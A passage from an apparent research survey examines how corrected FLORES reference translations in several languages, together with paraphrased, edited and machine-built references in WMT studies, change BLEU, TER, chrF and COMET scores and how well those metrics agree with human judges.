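The last column also gives roughly the most that any system's TER can change, so two systems can swap places only if their original scores differed by less than about twice that amount. This limit is about 2.6 points in the Northern Sotho devtest set, so the correction can reorder only systems that were already close. The limits are about 10.5 points in the isiZulu devtest set and about 24 in the Hausa dev set, both too large to rule out many changes in the ranking.

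The calculation also works in reverse to check published results. If someone reports that the correction raised a system's average COMET on Hausa devtest by 2 points, the 70 corrected sentences would have to have gained an average of 29 points each. That would be surprising, and a change in the COMET model or its software would be a more likely cause.

BLEU and TER follow the simple formula only roughly. TER divides all the edits in a test set by all the words in its references, so long sentences count for more. In a set with nine sentences of 10 words and one of 30, a correction that adds three edits to the long sentence raises that sentence's TER by 10 points. The TER of the whole set rises by 2.5 points (three edits over 120 words), while the formula predicts 1 point. If corrected sentences in FLORES are longer than average, perhaps because long sentences contain more mistakes, the TER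 estimates in the table are too low.

BLEU also pools its counts across sentences and then takes a geometric mean, which is not linear. Suppose that 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of a system's one- to four-word sequences match the reference, for a BLEU score of 20.8. A correction then raises each share by 10 percentage points in the sentences it affects, which contain 7% of the text. BLEU for those sentences alone rises by 11.2 points, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.78 for the whole set. The actual rise is 0.82. The difference can be larger when the corrected sentences matched the reference unusually well or badly. For example, a sentence with no matching four-word sequence has a BLEU score of 0 on its own, but its shorter matches still count in the pooled total.

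### What the COMET scores mean

The COMET scores hardly follow the amount of editing. Six of the seven are between 53.0 and 58.4, with TER between 17.2 and 23.6. The two isiZulu sets have the same COMET score, 53.0, although TER is 6.4 points higher in devtest. Only the heavily rewritten Hausa devtest sentences score much lower, at 42.1.

Unchanged text scores 100 on BLEU and 0 on TER, but it has no known score on COMET, whose network predicts a human rating and is not designed to give 100 when the output and the reference are identical. If an unchanged Hausa sentence scored 60, the dev corrections would have lowered the score by 6 points and the devtest corrections by 18. If it scored 80, the drops would have been 26 and 38. The researchers could have found the baseline for each language by scoring the corrected sentences against themselves, but they do not report this.

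It would help to know which COMET model they used, but their paper credits "the pre-trained models provided by Wang et al. (2024)" without naming one. Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023), in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, adapted COMET to African languages by replacing its encoder with AfroXLM-R, which had extra training on African text. They made two models that use the reference, as well as quality estimation models. Of the two, AfriCOMET-STL follows the standard COMET design, while AfriCOMET-MTL averages three scores, based on the source, the reference and both together. Masakhane, a research community for African language technology, hosts AfriCOMET-STL and *AfriCOMET-MTL*, and has since added *AfriCOMET-STL 1.1*, which uses a different encoder.

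The earlier draft shows how much the choice of model or settings may matter. Its isiZulu devtest figures are almost identical to the published ones, except for COMET:

| Version | Sentences corrected | Edits | TER | BLEU | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 227 | 879 | 23.5 | 70.8 | 75.8 |
| Published | 226 | 879 | 23.6 | 70.6 | 53.0 |

A difference of one sentence and a few words cannot explain a fall of 22.8 points. The draft's COMET scores are all between 72.9 and 80.4, while the published ones are all below 60. The researchers must have changed the model or how they ran it, although both versions credit the same source. The level of the published scores therefore depends more on the scoring setup than on the corrections.

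The model card for Masakhane's *AfriCOMET-STL* gives a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect translation, but even good systems average well below 1. Wang and colleagues adjusted the human ratings for each rater's strictness and then rescaled them to between 0 and 1, so only the highest adjusted ratings reach 1. In *AFRIDOC-MT*, Alabi, Azime and colleagues (2025) scored translations of health and technology news with AfriCOMET 1.1 and multiplied the results by 100. No system averaged above 80.5 in any translation direction, and systems that produced almost no usable Hausa scored in the low 20s.

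In the same study, the largest NLLB-200 model tested had COMET scores of about 71 into Hausa and 74 into isiZulu, with BLEU scores of only 21 to 26. The original FLORES text shares far more words with its corrected version, with BLEU scores of 57 to 76, yet its published COMET scores are much lower. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, but version 1.1 with its normal settings probably didn't produce the published scores. The draft's scores do fit its range, and they may also fit the ranges of the other AfriCOMET models.

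Another possibility is that the COMET scores came from a quality estimation model. Such a model would rate the original translation against the English and ignore the correction, so its scores would not measure change. Alabi and colleagues used such a model to check new human translations and had translators review every sentence that scored below 0.65. They found that a lower score did not necessarily mean a poor translation, so scores in the 50s for human translations would not be strange. But the paper on the FLORES corrections describes its COMET scores as comparisons between the two texts, and nothing in it confirms this explanation.

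Language coverage is another problem. AfroXLM-R's training included Hausa and isiZulu but not Northern Sotho or Xitsonga, and Masakhane calls results for uncovered languages "unreliable". The three highest COMET scores in the study are for Northern Sotho and Xitsonga, but they don't establish that the reviewers for those languages made the mildest corrections.

Only the two Hausa sets can be compared with the language and, presumably, the model held fixed. COMET is 12 points lower in devtest, where TER is twice as high, so the score did respond to heavier rewriting. But COMET also uses the English source, so part of the drop may occur because badly mistranslated originals score lower against the source, which could happen even if the reference were ignored.

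AfriCOMET is a reasonable choice for Hausa. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each metric's ranking of Hausa translations matched the ranking from native speakers' ratings, where 1 means the same order. AfriCOMET-MTL reached 0.62 and AfriCOMET-STL 0.52, compared with 0.30 for chrF++ and 0.20 for BLEU. They had no ratings for isiZulu, and the two models reached only 0.15 and 0.19 for its close relative isiXhosa. Newer metrics may do better. *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a metric built from more than 63,000 human ratings across 13 African language pairs, which significantly outperformed AfriCOMET.

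The Hausa ratings could also support a test that the correction study lacks. They cover NLLB-200 translations of sentences from FLORES dev and devtest, and Wang and colleagues scored those translations against the original references. Scoring them against the corrected references would show whether BLEU, chrF++ and AfriCOMET then agree better with the ratings. If the 250 rated dev sentences are typical of the dev set, about 160 of them have new references. All the rated translations come from one system, so this would test agreement on individual sentences but not the ranking of systems.

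## The same translations scored against old and new references

The teams that corrected the Tamazight and Norwegian texts each scored a fixed set of machine translations against different versions of the reference, so any change in a score comes from the reference alone. The Tamazight correction raised every system's score slightly. The latest Norwegian correction lowered every system's score by 6 to 9 BLEU points. The team that corrected the African texts compared the old wording with the new but scored no system output.

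### Eleven system settings in Tamazight

Öktem and colleagues corrected 339 of the 1,012 Tamazight devtest sentences, or 34%. Two linguists went through the whole set twice, relying mainly on dictionaries and grammars from IRCAM, the Moroccan institute that sets the written standard. Many of the errors were misspellings, such as "Nova Scotia" with a "b" instead of the standard "f". Others changed the meaning. One original translation rendered "for a few pennies" as a phrase meaning "just some few steps".

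The team then scored eleven system settings for translating English into Tamazight. Seven are ready-made: four versions of NLLB-200, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. The other four use the smallest NLLB model, which the team trained further. They trained one only on their corrected version of OLDI's Seed data, a separate set of 6,193 training sentences. For the other three, they added about 50,000 sentence pairs and varied the beam size, the number of candidate translations the software keeps while building a sentence.

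| System | BLEU, old → new | chrF++, old → new | TER, old → new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLLB 0.6B | 4.86 → 4.96 | 25.52 → 25.64 | 94.97 → 94.77 |
| NLLB 1.3B | 6.34 → 6.37 | 27.35 → 27.44 | 89.75 → 89.59 |
| NLLB 1.3B distilled | 6.84 → 7.02 | 28.93 → 29.07 | 86.24 → 85.99 |
| NLLB 3.3B | 7.52 → 7.68 | 29.70 → 29.80 | 83.52 → 83.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.70 → 4.83 | 26.40 → 26.56 | 86.59 → 86.27 |
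| Claude 3.5 | 5.43 → 5.51 | 27.33 → 27.42 | 82.25 → 82.19 |
| Claude 3.7 | 5.47 → 5.51 | 28.10 → 28.18 | 83.31 → 83.17 |
| NLLB 0.6B + Seed | 7.80 → 8.01 | 31.46 → 31.69 | 83.72 → 83.32 |
| NLLB 0.6B + Seed and other data | 8.64 → 8.84 | 32.50 → 32.71 | 82.17 → 81.87 |
| The same, beam size 2 | 9.12 → 9.38 | 33.26 → 33.52 | 81.38 → 80.97 |
| The same, beam size 8 | 9.42 → 9.69 | 33.79 → 34.05 | 81.92 → 81.49 |

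All 33 scores improved slightly. BLEU rose by 0.03 to 0.27 points and chrF++ by 0.08 to 0.26, while TER fell by 0.06 to 0.43. Scored against the new references, the old ones have a TER of 12.35 on the corrected sentences and about 4 over the whole set, so the correction could have moved any system's TER by roughly 4 points at most. The largest actual change was about a tenth of that. These systems need almost one edit for every reference word, so in most places the linguists corrected, the output probably matched neither the old word nor the new one.

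BLEU and chrF++ rank the eleven settings in the same order under both references, except that Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 tie on BLEU under the new one. On TER, one of the 55 pairs swaps, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.96. The model trained on Seed alone was 0.20 points behind NLLB 3.3B and is now 0.10 ahead. The choice of metric affects the ranking much more, since BLEU and TER order 13 of the 55 pairs differently under the old reference.

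It is encouraging that the order of the systems stayed the same, but this was an easy test because the correction barely changed the scores. Öktem and colleagues report no significance tests, and gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 TER points between systems this weak could easily come from the choice of test sentences.

### A model trained by the people who corrected the reference

The one swap benefits a model that the correctors trained on text their project had corrected using the same authorities. The four further-trained settings also gained about twice as much as the seven ready-made ones on every metric. On average, BLEU rose by 0.24 versus 0.10, chrF++ rose by 0.24 versus 0.11, and TER improved by 0.39 versus 0.18.

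Some of this may be arithmetic, because a system that already matches more of the reference can gain more when the revised reference is closer to its output. But that cannot explain all of it, because NLLB 3.3B and the model trained on Seed scored similarly under the old reference (BLEU 7.5 and 7.8), yet TER improved by 0.10 for NLLB 3.3B and by 0.40 for the Seed model.

The more likely reason is that the Seed model learned the correctors' conventions. If those conventions are the official standard, the extra points are fair, because a system should score better for writing standard Tamazight. But the standard leaves many choices open. For example, IRCAM's dictionaries list five verbs for "to give" without marking one as standard. If the correctors preferred one of them in both datasets, the Seed model gets points for using that verb, not for translating better.

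The possible bias is small compared with the team's main result. Training on Seed raised chrF++ by 6.05 points against the corrected reference and 5.94 against the old one, so the correction accounts for only 0.11 points of the improvement. The possible bias matters for close comparisons like the one on TER. The team could have isolated it by also training the same model on the uncorrected Seed data, but they report no such run.

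The effect can be much larger when the conventions differ more. In *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*, an NLLB model trained on Mozambican text ranked last of four systems against the South African Tsonga reference, with 17.5 spBLEU. Against the Mozambican Xichangana reference it ranked first, with 12.9, ahead of GPT-5.6 with 7.5. Both of these systems produced a separate translation for each variety, so this is not a pure rescoring of the same output. Still, it shows that the ranking can depend strongly on whether a system's training data and the reference follow the same conventions.

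### From Tamazight into English

Öktem and colleagues also report scores for translation from Tamazight into English, where the correction changed the input and not the reference.

BLEU rose for ten of the eleven settings, by up to 0.46 points, and the smallest NLLB model gained most. Öktem and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly worse on all three metrics, with BLEU falling from 21.34 to 21.31. Gemini was the best system in this direction by a wide margin. Perhaps it could already interpret the misspelled words, but a change this small may be chance.

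The model trained on Seed gained only 0.06 BLEU in this direction. NLLB 3.3B overtook it on chrF++, and NLLB 1.3B overtook it on TER. The model moved up one place when the corrected text was the reference but lost places when it was the source. This fits the idea that the model benefits from writing like the correctors, though differences this small are weak evidence.

The paper attributes a gain of 2.32 chrF++ points in translation into English to "corrections". But this is the Seed model's gain over the same model before the extra training, so it includes the whole effect of 6,193 more training sentences. The gain is slightly larger, 2.41 points, with the uncorrected Tamazight as input.

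### Three Norwegian systems against four references

In *Improved Norwegian Bokmål Translations for FLORES*, Mæhlum, Evensen and Scherrer (2025) compared four versions of the Norwegian text. The original dates from FLORES-101 and stayed the same in FLORES-200. In January 2024 they told its creators about unnatural and mistranslated sentences, and an updated version appeared in FLORES+ that November. They found serious errors in the update too, and published their own correction in 2025. They also converted the correction into Radical Bokmål, which uses forms such as "mjølk" instead of "melk" (milk).

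The two native speakers who made the 2025 correction spent about 25 hours each. Each corrected half of the sentences and then checked the other's half. They fixed errors in 71% of the dev sentences and 64% of the devtest sentences.

They translated the English dev set with OPUS-MT from the University of Helsinki, Google's MADLAD-400 and Meta's NLLB-200. Then they scored each output against all four references.

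| Reference | OPUS-MT (BLEU) | MADLAD (BLEU) | NLLB (BLEU) | OPUS-MT's lead over MADLAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 34.9 | 33.4 | 31.3 | 1.5 |
| 2024 update | 69.5 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 7.4 |
| 2025 correction | 60.1 | 56.1 | 52.0 | 3.9 |
| Radical version | 53.0 | 49.8 | 46.1 | 3.2 |

The same MADLAD translations score 33.4 or 62.1 depending on the reference. A score from early 2024 therefore can't be compared with a later one unless someone rescores the old output.

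The order of the three systems is the same in every row, and chrF gives the same order. This is weaker evidence of rank stability than it looks, because three systems make only three pairs and the changes were uneven. The 2024 update raised OPUS-MT's score by 34.6 points and MADLAD's by 28.7. If MADLAD had led OPUS-MT by 5 points against the original, it would have been about 1 point behind after the update. The 2025 correction lowered OPUS-MT's score by 9.4 points and MADLAD's by 6.0. The two systems' changes therefore differed by 3 to 6 points, far more than the gaps that often separate leading systems. The order held because OPUS-MT was already ahead when the update raised its score the most, and its lead was large enough to withstand the bigger drop from the correction.

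Mæhlum and colleagues suggest that the original reference is of limited use for telling systems apart because the gaps against it are small. But wider gaps are only better if they reflect real differences in quality. MADLAD's lead over NLLB is between 5% and 8% of NLLB's score in every row, so it grows in points mostly because all the scores are higher. OPUS-MT's lead over MADLAD grows from 4% to 12% after the 2024 update, so OPUS-MT's wording was especially close to the update's. We would need human ratings to know which gap is right.

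The 2025 correction and the update use the same English sentences and differ only in the reference wording. The correction's lower scores therefore do not mean that the translation task is harder, although Dale and colleagues describe it as a more challenging reference set than the update.

### What the radical version isolates

The radical version is a useful control because it has the same meaning as the 2025 correction and differs mainly in word forms. The BLEU score between the two versions is 87. The estimate from the section on BLEU implies that a system using only moderate forms would keep about 87% of its score when the reference becomes radical. The three systems kept 88% or 89%, so a uniform difference in norm explains nearly all of the fall and why the order did not change.

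Mæhlum and colleagues also had the systems translate the Norwegian versions into English. Switching from moderate to radical input lowered BLEU by only about 1 point for each system, compared with 6 or 7 points when the reference changed. The systems could translate from Radical Bokmål almost as well as from the moderate form. They lost points when translating into Norwegian because their output used the more common forms, which are just as correct.

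### Does the 2024 update resemble machine output?

No one has shown how the 2024 update was produced. Mæhlum and colleagues used it as the starting point for their correction because they assume its translators followed the FLORES rules, which forbid AI tools. They suggest that the update's high scores may come from translationese. Their evidence also fits an explanation they do not propose, that much of the text came from a machine translation system.

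The scores are the strongest evidence for this. The update and the original, supposedly two human translations of the same sentences, score 32 BLEU against each other. The three machine outputs score 31 to 35 against the original, so the update is about as far from it as they are. Against the update, the machine outputs score 59 to 70. The highest, OPUS-MT's 69.5, is not far below the 73.7 that the update scores against the 2025 correction, which two people made by editing the update.

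The changes are odd for a revision, because every sentence is different from the original and the update contains mistakes that a reviser could have avoided by looking at the old version. The update has "graver", a digger, for "engraver", where the original correctly had "gravør". It translates a bill in the legislature as "regning", the kind of bill a customer pays. In one sentence, "judges, lawyers, solicitors and attorneys" became "dommere, advokater, advokater og advokater", with the same word for the last three professions. Mæhlum and colleagues also found wrong noun genders and missing agreement, which they say are rare among native speakers, and they doubt that professional translators did all the work.

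The results for translation into English are consistent with this. MADLAD scored 43.7 BLEU when translating from the original Norwegian, 64.0 from the update and 56.2 from the 2025 correction. The update scored highest even though it contains more errors than the correction. Norwegian that copies English phrasing word for word usually translates back to the same English phrase, so higher scores in this direction do not always mean cleaner input.

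This evidence doesn't prove that the update used machine translation. A hurried human translator, or one who was not fluent in Norwegian, might also translate word for word and choose the wrong sense of "bill". The original is also a poor basis for comparison because it had its own unnatural sentences, and there is no other independent Bokmål translation to show how closely a good human version would match the systems. A more direct check would compare the update with 2024 output from commercial translation services and count identical sentences, much as the African-language team did with the Hausa text and Google Translate.

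If a machine did produce the update, the 2025 correction would have part of the same problem, because Mæhlum and colleagues deliberately kept the update's sentence structure and acceptable word choices. All three systems still score 21 to 25 points higher against the correction than against the original. Some of that difference may come from the original's poor quality, and some from machine wording left in the correction.

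### Why the scores rose in one language and fell in the other

The two corrections differed in how often the systems already used the corrected wording, and also in how much they could change the scores.

| | Tamazight devtest | Norwegian dev, 2024 update to 2025 correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences corrected | 34% | 71% |
| BLEU of the old text against the new | about 93 | 74 |
| Systems' BLEU before the correction | 4.7 to 9.4 | 59.0 to 69.5 |
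| Change in systems' BLEU | +0.03 to +0.27 | −6.0 to −9.4 |

The Tamazight figure of 93 is an estimate for the whole set. It combines a BLEU score of 80 on the corrected sentences with 100 on the unchanged ones.

In Tamazight, many of the reference errors were irregular, such as an unusual spelling of a name or a pronoun wrongly attached to a noun. A system is unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place, so correcting the reference doesn't lower its score and occasionally creates a match. The gains were tiny because so few words in the outputs matched the references to begin with.

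The Norwegian update had errors that systems also make. For chemical elements, all three systems wrote "elementer", a word taken from English, where the corrected text has "grunnstoffer". After the correction, the systems no longer got credit for such wording. By the estimate used for the radical version, they would have lost 16 to 18 BLEU points if they had shared every word that the correctors changed. The actual losses were 37% to 52% of that, with OPUS-MT at the top of the range. So at many of the corrected places, the systems must have had either the corrected wording or neither wording.

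The size and direction of the change therefore also depend on which version counts as old. Norwegian scores fell by 6 to 9 points from the 2024 update to the 2025 correction, but rose by 21 to 25 points from the original to the 2025 correction. Neither change measures how good the systems are.

### Learned metrics

Neither study used a learned metric. Öktem and colleagues used BLEU, chrF++ and TER, and Mæhlum and colleagues used BLEU and chrF. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* used COMET only to compare the old and new texts. Nobody seems to have published scores from learned metrics such as COMET, xCOMET or MetricX for the same system outputs against a FLORES reference before and after its correction.

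The lack of COMET scores is easier to excuse for Tamazight than for Norwegian. COMET's usual encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, was not trained on Tamazight text, so COMET scores for that language would mean little. The encoder was trained on Norwegian, and the Norwegian team already had three outputs and four references to score them against.

Other experiments are similar but don't compare original references with revised ones. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026) rescored the same outputs against new references, but these were in another language variety, and the only metrics were spBLEU and chrF++. On the dev set, Google led NLLB by 3.3 spBLEU points against the Tsonga reference and trailed it by 0.1 against the Xichangana one. On devtest, Google's lead shrank from 3.5 points to 1.3. Kim and colleagues compared the human-edited references in WMT24++ with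 deliberately damaged copies, not with the translations the editors started from.

Zouhar and colleagues rescored fixed outputs with COMET, using an official English-to-German reference and a human paraphrase of it. Besides the WMT 2020 entries described earlier, they tested 22 systems from WMT 2019. With the paraphrase, the scores of 21 systems fell by between 0.050 and 0.059, and the exception was by far the weakest system. Because the falls were so even, only two of the 231 system pairs swapped order, as one system passed two neighbours whose scores had been within 0.002 of its own.

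A paraphrase written by people is a mild test because it was not closer to one machine system's output than to another's. The WMT 2020 results include one entry that did share text with the old reference, a human translation labelled Ref-A, which is presumably the official reference. Its COMET score fell by 0.35 when the paraphrase replaced the official reference, while the machine systems' scores fell by between 0.18 and 0.22. Matching the reference had therefore raised Ref-A's score. If the Norwegian update came from a particular translation system, that system's COMET score could be raised in the same way, then drop when someone corrects the text.

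## Whether better references make metrics agree more with human judges

Nobody rated the Tamazight or Norwegian system outputs, so we can't tell from the changes in their scores whether the metrics became better or worse at measuring translation quality. Researchers have tested this more directly in well-resourced languages. They take translations that people have already rated, score them against different references and see which reference brings a metric closest to the ratings.

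### Paraphrased references

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag and colleagues suspected that translationese in the references distorted scores. Translators who work phrase by phrase tend to keep the word order of the source, and so do many translation systems. These systems match the reference more often than systems with more natural output, even if their translations are no better.

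They started from the official German reference for 1,997 English news sentences from WMT 2019. Ten professional linguists made a second translation without dictionaries or machine translation, and other linguists paraphrased both versions. In a trial on 100 sentences, the paraphrasers changed so little that the scores barely moved, so the final instructions were to change as much as possible without altering the meaning. For example, a reference describing church bells falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle was paraphrased so that the churches' problems silence the bells.

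Freitag and colleagues scored the 22 systems entered for the 2019 task against each reference and compared BLEU's ranking with the human one.

| Reference | Accuracy rating (0 to 100) | Kendall's tau, BLEU against human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the official translation | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |

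The 22 systems make 231 pairs, so an increase in tau from 0.72 to 0.79 means BLEU put about eight more pairs in the right order. The gain was clearest among the best systems, where BLEU with the official reference did worst. On the 2018 test set, a paraphrased reference raised BLEU's tau from 0.75 to 0.91. Most other metrics improved too, but TER stayed at 0.71 on the 2019 set.

The seven best systems scored between 42 and 46 BLEU against the official reference but only between 13 and 15 against its paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues looked at which four-word sequences the winning system shared with each reference. With ordinary references, the most common match was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrases, the top matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Most of the lost points had therefore come from stock phrasing,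 which is weak evidence of which system is better. Facebook's system, which the raters put first, ranked sixth of the seven against the official reference and first, by only 0.2 points, against the paraphrase.

A comparison of three systems shows that this bias can make BLEU disagree with human raters. One system was a baseline, one had extra training data made by machine-translating German text into English, and one passed its output through a model that makes German more natural. Raters preferred the other two to the baseline, but BLEU with the official reference put the baseline first, at 39.4 against 37.9 and 34.6. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as the raters.

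### Building a system with paraphrased references

In a follow-up, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) tested whether developers build a better system when they use paraphrased references. They built two English-to-German systems from the same candidate components, keeping whatever raised BLEU on the 2018 test set, with standard references for one system and paraphrased references for the other. Combining four models, for example, raised BLEU from 47.7 to 49.8 with standard references but lowered it from 13.8 to 13.7 with paraphrased ones, so only the first system included this step.

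| Result on the 2019 test set | Developed with standard references | Developed with paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, standard reference | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Quality rating by linguists (6 is perfect) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The linguists clearly preferred the system even though it lost 5 BLEU points, a drop that would lead most developers to discard it. The paraphrases may not fully explain this preference, because the two development sets also contained different sentences. Half of the standard set was originally written in German, while the paraphrased set contained only sentences originally written in English.

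### A bad reference in 2023

Those experiments changed the style of references that were already good. In *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023) replaced a bad one, the Chinese-to-English reference that annotators ranked 12th of 16. For each of 1,177 sentences, they picked the translation with the lowest MQM error score, whether a person or a system had produced it. The reference's average score fell from 4.83 error points per sentence to 0.66.

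With the new reference, every metric that uses references agreed better with the annotators, on both single segments and whole systems. When the exercise was repeated for English to German, where the human reference was already better than every system, agreement on single segments hardly changed, and agreement on whole systems rose for some metrics and fell for others.

Part of the Chinese-to-English gain was guaranteed, because the same ratings were used to choose the references and to evaluate the metrics. If annotators rate a system's sentence highest, it becomes the reference, and any sensible metric then gives that sentence the highest score. Freitag and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it cherry-picking. The problem also affects the comparison between the two directions, because systems supplied 82% of the new Chinese-to-English references and only 47% of the English-to-German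 ones.

### The 2020 result that found almost no effect

In *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020) used two human references for each of five translation directions, plus a paraphrased one for English to German. They correlated each metric's system scores with human ratings, leaving out systems far better or worse than the rest. The choice of reference rarely mattered. For English to German, BLEU's correlation stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 with every reference, and COMET's between 0.85 and 0.87. Using all the references together did not consistently improve the correlations.

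The same study contains an exception. When metrics scored one English-to-German human translation against the other, the overlap metrics placed it below about ten machine systems, although raters had ranked the two human translations first and fourth. When the paraphrase was the reference, every reference-based metric except Prism put both human translations above all the machines. The linguists had paraphrased one of the two translations, which may have inflated its score, and most metrics did rank it above the other, contrary to the raters. But the other translation also scored above the machines, so the paraphrase helped metrics recognise a good translation in a different style.

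### Editing an existing reference

*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* describes the experiment that most resembles a FLORES correction, because people edited existing references. It started with four Czech translations of English news sentences from WMT 2020. Two came from ordinary translation companies, one from a more expensive company and one from academics who study translation. Laypeople, students and professional translators then edited all four. The researchers measured how well metrics agreed with human judges on single sentences, using pairs of system outputs whose human ratings differed by more than 25 points out of 100.

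| Reference | Tau for BLEU | Tau for COMET (2022 version) | Average of six metrics | Average after professional editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company 1 | 0.082 | 0.189 | 0.129 | 0.154 |
| Ordinary company 2 | 0.103 | 0.195 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Better company | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.159 |
| Academics | 0.103 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.149 |

Professional editing made the worst reference as useful as the unedited translation from the better company. That reference consisted largely of corrected output from one of the competing systems, so it had the same fault people suspect in the Hausa and Norwegian texts. Across three groups of editors and four references, editing improved average agreement with human judges in 11 of 12 cases. It also lowered the raw scores, in one case from 37.1 to 31.0 BLEU, so a drop in scores after a correction doesn't mean the correction was a mistake.

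BLEU benefited much more than COMET from revised references. Professional edits to the worst reference raised BLEU's tau by 0.035 and COMET's by 0.008. Gains were smaller when the original reference was better, and student edits to the academics' translation slightly reduced agreement with human judges. Laypeople's edits helped the two best references more than professionals' edits did. The accuracy of the edits doesn't easily explain this, and some of the differences are probably noise in a dataset this small.

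The academics' translation was the best by human standards but only the second-best reference. The academics had often restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, so the systems' more literal output matched their translation less well. This seems to contradict Freitag and colleagues' finding that less literal, paraphrased references helped, possibly because they compared whole systems, while this study compared single sentences, where one unusual wording can determine the score.

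The researchers illustrate this with the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best". One system's translation of it scored from 10 to 100 BLEU, depending on which of 13 good Czech references was used. Its COMET score, multiplied by 100, ranged from 78 to 131.

### More than one reference

Using several references should help, because even a good one can happen to give poor agreement with human judges. In the Czech study, averaging each metric's scores over all four original translations gave a tau of 0.166, compared with 0.154 for the best single translation, and the gains levelled off at about seven references. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) also proposes adding reference texts to bring metrics closer to human judgement.

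For ranking whole systems, extra references have helped less. In the 2019 data, BLEU had a tau of 0.75 with all four references together and 0.79 with one paraphrase alone. Across a thousand sentences, the effects of chance differences in wording mostly average out, but a bias towards literal wording remains, even with a second reference if both translators share that habit.

The Czech results suggest that when a poor reference is corrected, it is better to score against the new version alone than against both. Averaging over the worst reference and its professional edit gave a tau of 0.144, compared with 0.154 for the edit alone. Including the old reference still rewards outputs that contain its errors.

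### Why the studies disagree

The language pair does not explain the conflict, since the paraphrasing experiment and the 2020 metrics task both used English to German. The kind of metric explains only part of it. Across the four Czech references, BLEU's tau varied by about a third and COMET's by 3%, which fits Vamvas and colleagues' finding that training on human ratings makes a metric less sensitive to poor references. But BLEU, which is not trained on human ratings, hardly changed in the 2020 task either.

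Differences in reference quality are a better explanation. In 2020, raters placed the two English-to-German references near the top. In 2023, the bad Chinese-to-English reference had 4.83 error points, against 2.10 for the best system. The English-to-German reference that year was already better than the systems, and replacing it made little difference. Professional editing of the Czech references brought a gain of 0.025 for the worst one but only 0.002 for the one by academics. A reference that is worse than the systems seems to make metrics agree much less with human judges, while improving one that is already better than the systems helps little.

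The 2020 study was also a weak test. It compared 11 English-to-German systems, which make 55 pairs, so an improvement as large as the one from paraphrasing in 2019 would have corrected the ranking of about two pairs. Its human ratings were less precise because they came from direct assessment. Freitag and colleagues switched to professional MQM annotation because crowd ratings had proved unreliable for good translations. In three of the five directions, those into English, raters compared each translation with a reference instead of the source. A flaw in that reference could mislead both the raters and the metric, which would hide the flaw's effect on their agreement.

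Paraphrasing works differently, since the paraphrases were rated slightly less accurate than the originals. They help when some systems' translations are more natural than others', and the 11 systems of 2020 may have been too similar in style for paraphrases to help.

### References built from machine translations

Human references are expensive, and ten language pairs in the 2026 WMT translation task had none. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built substitutes for all sixteen pairs in their study, *In the Blind*. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with various prompts, quality estimation models scored the translations, and software kept one per document. GPT-5.5 repaired a few of the weakest.

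Kanojia and colleagues then ranked 30 systems by chrF on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation. The ranking agreed with human ratings at a tau of 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones. Raters had given the human translations 83.7 out of 100 and the machine-made ones 78.0, so the lower-rated translations again made equally good references. Raters did not score the same segments for every system, but the comparison between the references is fair because both tau values use the same data. The test covered only chrF and only the six language pairs that had human references.

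GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the machine-made references and had the highest chrF of any system against them over all sixteen pairs, but human raters ranked it eighth. The human ratings confirm here the same bias that people suspect in the Hausa text that resembles Google Translate output.

At first, the selection step also chose many documents in the wrong language because it relied only on quality estimation. A language detector flagged 154 of its choices. Nine of these were false alarms because Indonesian and Malay are similar, but 54 of the 198 Kazakh documents were in other languages, nearly all in Russian. For one film transcript, MetricX-24 gave a fluent Russian version an error score of 1.65, better than the 2.58 it gave a correct Kazakh one. Kanojia and colleagues solved this by penalizing output in the wrong language.

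### How much a reference still adds

A metric can avoid bad references by not using any. The 2023 metrics task allows a fairly direct test of this approach, because several metrics came in versions with and without a reference. The table shows how closely each metric's system scores correlated with MQM scores. The last column is the official overall score, which also counts agreement on single segments.

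| Metric | English to German | Hebrew to English | Chinese to English (bad reference) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xCOMET, combined models | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.927 | 0.825 |
| The same without a reference | 0.974 | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.808 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.977 | 0.910 | 0.873 | 0.808 |
| The same without a reference | 0.969 | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.800 |
| COMET | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.898 | 0.779 |
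| CometKiwi (no reference) | 0.946 | 0.860 | 0.963 | 0.782 |
| BLEU | 0.917 | 0.769 | 0.734 | 0.696 |

With sound references, all three learned metrics agreed more with human judges than their reference-free counterparts did. With the bad reference, COMET did much worse than CometKiwi, its reference-free counterpart. This is cleaner evidence that a reference can harm a metric than the result with the replacement reference, because nobody used the ratings to build the bad one. xCOMET and MetricX-23 still did better than their reference-free versions with the bad reference, perhaps because larger models can make better use of a flawed reference. But the advantage was small, and on single segments MetricX-23 did better without the reference in two of the three translation directions.

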